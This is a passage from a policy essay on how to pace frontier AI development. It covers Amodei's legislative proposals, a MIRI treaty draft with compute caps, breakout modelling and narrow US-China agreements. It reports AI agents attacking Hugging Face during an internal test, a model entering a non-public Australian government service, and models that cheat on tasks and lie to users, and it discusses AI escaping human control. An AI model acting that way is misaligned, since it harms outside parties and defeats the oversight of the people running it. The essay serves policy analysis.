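The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that wants a longer lead to gain time and leverage, is more cautious about spending it. It examined the claims behind the employees' letter and found some evidence that companies are close to automating their research. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR is that AI will do more than 99% of the research tasks by 2032. The arguments that this automation would be dangerous, and that pacing is the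 right response, are more qualitative.

IFP also reports a disagreement about whether AI progress is speeding up. Anthropic's own tests put its recent Mythos models on a new, faster trend, but the independent research group Epoch AI saw no acceleration as of August. Amodei dates the acceleration to roughly this summer, so August may have been too early for Epoch AI to detect it.

Given this uncertainty, IFP proposes conditional pacing. The government would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to deploying existing AI more widely or making further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

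Most of the think tank's 23 recommendations prepare for that decision. To lengthen the lead, it wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, action against distillation, better protection of models against theft, and enough electricity for new data centres. It also proposes a large programme on verification. CAISI, with a budget of at least $84 million a year, would help lead a consortium with industry to build test equipment and a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing in other countries without those countries' help. American officials would use their existing dialogue with China to draw up guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

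The combination is sensible because most of it would be useful even if automated research proved harmless. It also keeps both courses open, since a government needs inspection technology to offer a credible deal and may need chip controls to have much that China wants. But the thresholds will be difficult to use. If progress is exponential, officials may have very little time between seeing that a company has crossed one and having to act, as IFP itself recognises.

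### The legislation Amodei proposed

In November, Amodei (2026) followed his earlier principles with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five elements for a federal bill: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry. Amodei said the company had also taken first steps towards following the rest of the framework voluntarily.

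The speed limit is the most significant of the five because it would restrict what a company does inside its laboratory. Testing a model before release does little about a model that a company uses privately to design the next one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and does not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. On China, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back. To that end, he supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. He still wants to negotiate with Beijing on safety, but without relaxing export controls.

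Anthropic's CEO wrote in November that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, because he believes companies can build powerful AI safely and authoritarian states must not build it first. In December he said he would back a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

### Whether the companies need permission to slow down

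David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied to Amodei's September essay the next day. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He said they were the frontier and the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and he did not want a government approval process to replace product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. He told CBS News that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic".

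Amodei's company, Anthropic, had already said that one laboratory pausing alone would "change who the front-runner is". The arithmetic above applies to companies as well as countries. If Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI, it could gain two months by slowing down, but OpenAI would then be in front and free to continue. Still, Sacks is right that the companies can do more on their own than they have done. Two months is better than nothing, and OpenAI delayed some of its training after the Hugging Face attack without any waiver.

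His reliance on liability is less convincing. Courts award damages after the harm, and a company can pay only what it has. Amodei thinks a swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which few companies could cover. This is one reason he wants regulation as well as liability. Liability may still work well enough for smaller harms.

Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models soon after calling for pacing. This does not strictly contradict what Amodei proposed, because he had said that training and technical progress would continue. But outsiders do not know when the companies would otherwise have released those models, so they cannot tell whether the companies slowed down at all. Any voluntary slowdown has this weakness unless it comes with a published schedule or a measurable limit, because a company could change nothing and still say it is pacing.

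### Who decides, and who profits

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry design its own restraints. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He thinks that all three steps would benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way.

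Karpf's best point is about the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but governments require those supervisors and can punish a bank that misbehaves. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and does similar work for a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator earns as much as they do, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. He thinks the likely result is something like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

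Amodei partly answers this by asking governments to require the same access at other companies, a requirement he later included in his outline for a law. Karpf replies that a rule copied from Anthropic's existing practice would give Anthropic an advantage. It might, but a rule isn't bad just because one company already follows it. The more useful conclusion is that a public body should choose the evaluators, pay them and act on what they report.

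The request for an antitrust exemption deserves particular suspicion, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Companies that agreed to slow down together would be agreeing not to compete on what their customers care about most, and the leading company would keep its lead. One attraction of coordinated pacing, according to Amodei himself, is that developers would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage". An exemption covering only government-approved safety limits would carry less risk than a general one. Huang, who opposes a slowdown, also has a commercial interest, since his company sells the chips that faster development requires.

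A different objection to Anthropic's strategy, from Mowshowitz, is that by racing to the front the company makes the others race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. He says that Anthropic can pull others towards safer practices more strongly when it leads, though its example has some effect even when it does not. If those practices are still far short of what superintelligence requires, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading them is not worth the acceleration.

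### What a lead secures

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that Amodei has shown why a Chinese lead would be so disastrous. A country can have the best models and still be behind in robots, cyber defence or factories that use AI. To dominate another country with drones, it also needs minerals, production lines, trained engineers and armed forces that can use the results. A lead of a few months on a test of models does not show whether one side has the advantage that matters, which is the ability to do something to the other that the other cannot counter.

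If Bauschard is right, Amodei's limit is too strict. Letting democracies slow down only by the length of their lead makes sense only if something terrible would happen soon after China caught up. If China catching up, or even moving slightly ahead, would be a manageable setback, the United States could reasonably slow down for longer. The main reason to think otherwise is that recursive self-improvement might make a short lead permanent.

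Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the September essay. When Amodei discusses safety, he fears that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he treats the same systems as weapons that the state can control. Someone unsure which will happen can consistently fear both, and Amodei does say that Chinese projects would face the alignment risks first. But the two fears support different policies. The more likely it is that nobody can control such systems, the less it matters which country builds them, and the more of its lead the United States should be willing to spend on safety.

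A long lead might also provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. Nobody can say how likely this is. The risk is greatest in the first half of the plan, because the United States would have to build a lead of a year or more before China could see whether the Americans really meant to slow down.

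## The case for a treaty that halts development at a set limit

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety work, but people who want a treaty think the work may take decades, far longer than any lead the United States could build. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contained an early draft of such a treaty. The most detailed version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop general-purpose AI from advancing until people know how to build superintelligence safely.

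### A race that nobody wins

The argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers run an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Scher and colleagues point out that companies have not solved problems much easier than controlling a superintelligence. Users can still talk models out of their safeguards, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened after Scher and colleagues wrote, is further evidence that present methods fail, though it does not show that better ones are impossible.

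If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters who builds it. One that escaped from a laboratory in California would endanger Americans as much as one that escaped in Beijing, and a six-month US lead would only make it more likely that an American developer made the fatal mistake. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft concludes that building machines that go rogue is in no one's interest.

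Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, and many people in the field put the danger at least that high. Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Whether a 10% risk is enough to justify the limit depends on how bad losing control would be. Suppose, as before, that the United States values winning at 1, losing to China at 0 and a world without superintelligence at 0.6, and has an 80% chance of winning. Add a 10% chance that the winner loses control. If that is no worse than losing to China, racing is worth 0.72, which is more than 0.6, so the United States should race. The limit is better if losing control is worth less than −1.2, meaning that the gap in value between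 a Chinese victory and losing control is more than 1.2 times the gap between an American victory and a Chinese one. Most people would probably agree that it is if losing control means extinction, although the calculation holds only if both countries keep the limit.

Finally, the limit has to bind everyone capable of building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A domestic ban, such as the one Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed, would therefore need counterparts abroad. A government also has little reason to hold back if it expects its rivals to go on.

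Someone can accept the argument about the danger and still doubt that a treaty is the best remedy, or that governments need one now. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that popularised the argument, defends those two claims far less fully than its claims about the danger.

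Scher and colleagues want to halt development early because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to stop later. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. The world would have much more capable AI in the meantime, but the plan relies on both governments recognising the stopping point before they pass it.

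### What the draft would forbid

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. A technical body would track chips, approve training runs and adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either council member. Other countries could sign but would have no vote. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

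The draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with the approval of US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
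| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Keeping a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

These ceilings are low. GPT-4 probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the pause the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would have allowed training runs at least ten times the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about three times the limit. People could keep using such models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues chose low figures partly to leave a margin for better training methods, and they describe all their numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

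The limits on training and on chips are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model, but would need years to train a forbidden one.

Companies could keep their chips and use them for permitted work under inspection. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and if they could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, its operator would have to switch them off. However, the draft's timetable is inconsistent, because its articles give each country 120 days to find and gather every covered cluster, while an appendix allows two years for the smallest, which are the hardest to find.

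Limits on compute would not stay effective for long without limits on research. Better methods let a developer reach the same ability with less computation, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in about two years a training run at the 10²⁴ ceiling would achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of up to a sixtyfold reduction each year, which would shorten the two years to about seven months.

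The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, spread training across many small sites, or improve AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Work on particular uses, such as diagnosing illness or discovering drugs, could continue.

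One assumption in the draft is already out of date. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. A year later, Amodei said AI's own contribution to research was the main reason for faster progress. A cap on training does not stop people from using existing models to look for better training methods.

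Barnett, who helped write the draft, explains that such a model is so hard to contain because a company may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train it but only a few to run it, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Governments that signed a treaty now would probably have to restrict how companies use their best existing models as well as how they train new ones. Barnett and the other drafters expected such controls to be more intrusive than anything they had proposed.

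### Enforcement and staged entry

Countries that stayed outside the agreement would have trouble buying AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country, member or not, tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Abecassis, a co-author, compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former enemies.

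The draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the country has not announced that aim. This spares members an argument about intentions, but it also means that an ordinary commercial training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could provide legal grounds for an attack.

Enforcement is weakest against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. The council must agree unanimously to send inspectors to a suspected secret site or to find that a member has broken the agreement, so either country could block an inspection of its own hidden data centres. Each would still have inspectors at the other's declared sites, its own spies, and the right to act alone on credible evidence. But acting alone might mean attacking a nuclear power, so the main deterrent between the two would probably be the threat to resume development.

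Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once, and they accept that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI thinks that a frightening accident or a surge of public support could create it quickly. In the meantime, the draft's appendix describes one possible sequence:

1. The two countries promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking their own chips.
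2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information about powerful systems and data centres each year, and warn each other before major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. They bring the full agreement into force.
5. They use the time to work on alignment and on the social effects of superintelligence.
6. They put the solutions into practice and build superintelligence safely.

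The United States and China have started on part of the second stage. Besides the alert system for AI incidents, they agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither step requires them to disclose a data centre or give notice of a training run, so they are still a long way from negotiating a limit.

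### When the limits should end

The purpose of an agreement determines when it should end, and countries may agree to the same limit for different reasons. One government may fear that AI will escape human control, while another is more worried about engineered pandemics or mass unemployment. A breakthrough in alignment would satisfy the first, but the second would still want to keep the limit. Finke (2026) therefore argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that signatories need to agree on their reasons as well as their restrictions.

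Existing treaties offer limited guidance on when a halt should end. Finke examined eight, covering nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none sets out the conditions under which it would have done its job and should lapse. Their exit terms deal mainly with countries that want to leave early. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, for example, let either side withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members do not recognise its withdrawal.

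Each way of deciding when to relax a limit on AI has a drawback. A fixed date is easy to check, but companies could spend the last year or two preparing to race. Governments could wait for a long period without AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit might cause one, and a good record with weak models is little evidence that stronger ones are safe. They could ask a council of experts, but a government that disagreed with the experts might resent being bound by them. Finke cares most that a condition tracks the real danger, and next that it leaves governments enough freedom, because a country that feels trapped is more likely to cheat.

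Finke's solution adapts the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before deciding what to do. AI moves too fast for that, so Finke would impose the limit at once and postpone only the decision about how to lift it. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for lifting it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could leave with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to put up a frontier data centre. Finke includes this exit mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would drop it if no outside country could catch up.

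The MIRI draft has no end date. It suggests lifting the limits once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work, governments can control misuse, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. It does not specify how many years or how much agreement would be enough, and either China or the United States could block any relaxation. A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large AI clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Critics can therefore reasonably worry that a temporary halt would become permanent.

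The proposals differ mainly in what happens when governments disagree. Under the MIRI draft the limits stay, while under Finke's plan they can lapse after five years. If uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, keeping limits a decade too long is a much smaller mistake than letting them lapse too early. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects AI to cure diseases may reasonably prefer Finke's version. But a five-year limit would do little good if alignment takes 20 years, and everyone would know when the race might restart.

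### Delayed benefits and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. They reply that people could keep the AI services they already have, and that the technical body could exempt safe projects, such as medical ones, even from the 10²⁴ ceiling. These exemptions would reduce the losses considerably. They would not preserve the benefits that come from general ability, because the agreement would forbid a model that is much better at science in general.

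The halt might also slow safety research. Amodei thinks researchers learn more from stronger models, and if he is right, they might learn still more from models beyond today's. The draft would let researchers keep studying existing systems but not build stronger ones to test their ideas or help with the work. Its proponents answer that AI capable of solving alignment might itself be too dangerous to build. This disagreement is hard to settle in advance, and it affects how long a halt would need to last.

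Another objection is that the agreement would give two governments too much power. They would decide how much computation everyone else may use, monitor researchers and claim a right to attack violators. They could even amend the agreement without the consent of its other members. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse some of these powers, but they think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

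They may be right about that comparison, but it does not justify every power in the draft. Giving other members a vote on amendments, for instance, would not make it any easier to build superintelligence. The draft keeps the council small because a larger one might act more slowly, but emergency changes would not have to wait for the council, since the head of the technical body can already tighten the limits for 30 days without its approval.

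### Breakout becomes quicker

A country breaks out of an agreement when it leaves or cheats and gains a decisive advantage before others can respond. The draft leaves the means to do this in place. By the draft's figures, 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours and complete a training run a thousand times larger in about four months. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, but a government that seized the data centres in its country would already have chips to start with.

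The danger grows if companies keep installing chips during the halt. Gan models two countries that pause with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused, because it learns mostly from the leader and has less to learn as it gets closer. Because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, a follower that resumed a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months, and one that resumed after two years would need 5.7. If a violation took ten months to detect, it would be caught in time at the start of the agreement but too late a year into it.

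Inspectors therefore have to work faster each year, which costs more. In the main example, the inspections needed to deter cheating become too expensive after about 19 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement lasts 25 months, and if inspection costs half as much it lasts nearly 32. These figures depend on values Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. The more reliable conclusion is that a promise that is safe at the start can become unsafe even if nobody has cheated.

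Gan's standard of success is also too low for people who fear extinction. At the start of the example, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, because that is enough to deter cheating. Even the most inspection the two countries would pay for raises that chance only to about half. Someone who thinks one successful breakout could kill everyone would want much better odds, though governments that shared this fear would presumably pay for more inspection. The model may also exaggerate the danger of cheating. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen position, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after the pause ends, so the follower gains from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable.

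The draft partly addresses this problem by allowing the council to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, which would slow the growth that drives Gan's result. But the limit is optional, and both countries would have to agree to it. An agreement meant to last for decades should probably include one from the start. The ban on chip research would also help, though ideas are harder to control than factories. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies would notice a large secret project but might miss a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

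Scher and colleagues also considered stronger measures. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or the coalition could destroy its AI chips and close the factories that make them. A country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. But Scher and colleagues decided that the extra warning was not clearly worth losing the AI services people already use.

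## The case for narrow agreements alongside competition

A country can refuse to limit its own AI and still want to prevent an accident in a rival's laboratory, or to keep the rival from mistaking an accident for an attack. The position closest to US practice in late 2026 is that the United States and China should keep competing over capability and make agreements only where both would lose from an accident or a misunderstanding.

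In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia is an American ally, but if an American company's model had got into a Chinese ministry instead, officials in Beijing might well have taken the intrusion for an attack.

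### Why such agreements are easier to reach

A narrow agreement, such as one to warn each other of AI accidents, needs little inspection because neither country gains much by breaking it. Hiding an accident mostly raises a government's risk of retaliation, whereas secretly training a forbidden model gives it a better model. Officials may still keep quiet if they think nobody has traced the accident to them, because a truthful warning reveals what the model can do and how poorly its developers contained it.

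Such agreements also don't require either country to give up its position. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal. The two issues have stayed separate so far. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and three days later Trump and Xi still discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen.

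Supporters also hope that small agreements will build habits that a larger one would need. Officials who have compared testing methods know whom to call and may have settled some definitions before anyone proposes a harder agreement. Kyle Chan thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reported, though he warns that distrust could hinder progress.

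This approach makes most sense if neither country can win the AI race outright. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in a national security publication, argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives a country a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. If that is right, the two countries can compete indefinitely and mainly need to avoid disasters. But if recursive self-improvement can turn a short lead into a permanent one, an agreement that does not cover capability leaves the greatest danger unaddressed. Such an agreement would also do little about AI that escapes human control, because a warning comes only after something has gone wrong.

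### What the two governments have agreed

The first agreement of this kind predates Trump's return to office. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting, without offering a way to check it.

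Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and predicted that future talks would manage tensions and limit risks rather than resolve the main conflicts. The AI agreements that followed fit that prediction fairly well.

After the September summit with Xi in Washington, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both in almost the same words, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements side by side. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree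 to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The texts differ in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", but the State Council kept calling it AI. This may be only a matter of taste. The governments have not published a definition of a reportable incident.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Besides the exchange of testing methods, he expected the two sides to discuss how to keep the technology under human judgement. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these topics. They may therefore be American hopes rather than a joint agenda.

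After the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It did not mention military decisions.

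| Meeting | What the governments agreed | Who announced it | Details not made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both | How either country would check |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both | Agreed agenda |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Both | Threshold, staff, response to an alert |
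| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | The United States | Which decisions count, how either country would check |

None of this limits what either country may build. The dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### Whether the dialogue has met

A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that Chinese and US officials had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). He reported agreement on several trade matters but described no result on AI.

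The next session was due in November. A week before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, but Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no separate session. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026), an opinion article in Caixin, still had a caption dating the next round to November. By early December, neither government appeared to have reported a separate session or published any document from the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, but a private meeting would do little to reassure anyone outside the two governments.

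### How much a warning would help

An incident channel works only if the country that receives a warning has reason to believe it. Suppose that Chinese officials discover an American AI agent inside a power company's network and think it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Suppose also that the United States would notice a real accident and send a warning in time in half of cases, and that an attacker would send a false warning in a fifth of cases. A warning should then lower the officials' estimate of the chance that this was an attack from 50% to about 29%, while the absence of a warning should raise it to about 62%.

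These figures are illustrative, but whenever honest countries send warnings more often than attackers do, an unreported accident looks more suspicious with a channel than without one. Good monitoring inside the companies therefore matters as much as the link between the governments. If the United States noticed nine accidents in ten, a warning would lower the chance of an attack to about 18%. In July, OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until about a week after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If the target had been Chinese, Washington might have had nothing to report for most of that week.

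The governments also need to decide what to report. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article described by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to report an incident or shared understanding of how to respond. Without these, a technical fault could still look like an attack. Officials can fix much of this without giving up any capability. They could publish a list of incidents that always require a call, such as an AI agent entering a foreign government's network, and name the offices that must answer. They could also rehearse with hypothetical incidents to test whether the right people answer and whether each side understands the other's technical evidence.

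### Humans in military decisions

The Shenzhen understanding differs from an incident channel because a country might gain by breaking it. Human approval takes time, so if only one side's drones or cyber weapons had to wait for an officer, that side could lose a fast engagement. Whether the weapons wait might depend on a software setting that no satellite can detect and that an army could change during a war.

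Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". That claim is reasonable for nuclear weapons and large attacks, because leaders want to decide for themselves whether to start a war rather than leave the decision to a machine. A promise to do what each government would do anyway can last without inspectors. The claim is less convincing for missile defence, or for defending a network against attacks that unfold in seconds, where commanders may see human approval as a weakness.

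The scope is also unclear. In the same interview, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles might break the first rule but satisfy the second. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

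Vague wording can help two rivals reach agreement. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the Beijing summit and found that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity does little harm in a communiqué about friendly relations, but it could be dangerous in a military crisis, when each side might sincerely believe that the other had broken a rule they had never defined.

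### Trump's refusal and the proposals in between

Trump treated the September agreement as enough. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that he was reluctant to add guardrails, rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. In November, his Treasury secretary promoted exchanges with China on model testing. The administration is apparently willing to talk about safety but not to accept obligations, though it has not said where one becomes the other.

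Several people want to go further without capping capability. In the Caixin article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This would build on the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects, since regulators who had compared tests could then require similar ones. Each government could enforce these requirements at home. But requirements tied to release would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were running in an internal OpenAI test.

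Representative Khanna's call for "basic inspections and safety standards" would add some checking. Inspectors could confirm that a laboratory isolates dangerous tests and monitors its agents, which would be useful even if the countries never agreed to cap the size of the models they train. But inspections would end the main convenience of narrow agreements, which is that neither side has to let the other in. Khanna's phrase leaves open who would inspect, and whether they would see the models themselves or only the safety procedures. Reading a company's safety records would reveal much less than testing its best unreleased model, but would also pose much less of a security risk.

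The Cipher Brief article calls for "targeted safety agreements with enforcement mechanisms", combined with closer cooperation among allies and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. It calls for policy to address dangers such as misuse by malicious actors and accidental military escalation. Enforcement would go well beyond the present arrangements, under which neither country has announced a penalty for failing to send an alert.

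### Whether small agreements lead to larger ones

The two years since Lima offer some support for the hope that narrow agreements lead to broader ones. In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, and by Bessent's account Trump and Xi have now extended the principle to all major military action, even though Trump was hostile to much of what Biden had done. Bessent also expects more to come. He said in his November speech that the need for "new areas of risk management" will grow as AI advances.

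But the agreement is no stronger now that it covers more, and neither version includes a way to check compliance. Dialogue has also been fragile. After the Geneva talks in May 2024, the governments apparently did not hold official talks on AI again until September 2026. Relations now depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Bessent said the relationship between the two presidents defined ties between their countries, and they were due to meet in Miami in December for the fourth time in a year, according to Newsroom America. Analysts told CBS News that the September summit mattered because it set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating. Such groups can outlast a friendship between presidents if each government gives them permanent staff.

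Critics of narrow agreements fear that they will replace stronger ones. A president who can point to a hotline and a dialogue may face less pressure to accept limits, and Trump refused further measures within days of announcing both. However, he had rejected global controls before Xi arrived and would probably have refused limits anyway. So far, there is little sign that the hotline or the dialogue led either government to drop a stronger measure.

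Slowness is a more serious problem than substitution. About 30 months passed between the Geneva talks and the Shenzhen understanding, and the two governments have still not published a threshold for an alert. If Amodei is right about how soon a swarm of agents could become dangerous, another 30 months would be far too long. Someone who expects slower AI progress, or thinks companies can contain their own models, has more reason to be patient.

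## How large the lead is and whether US measures widen it

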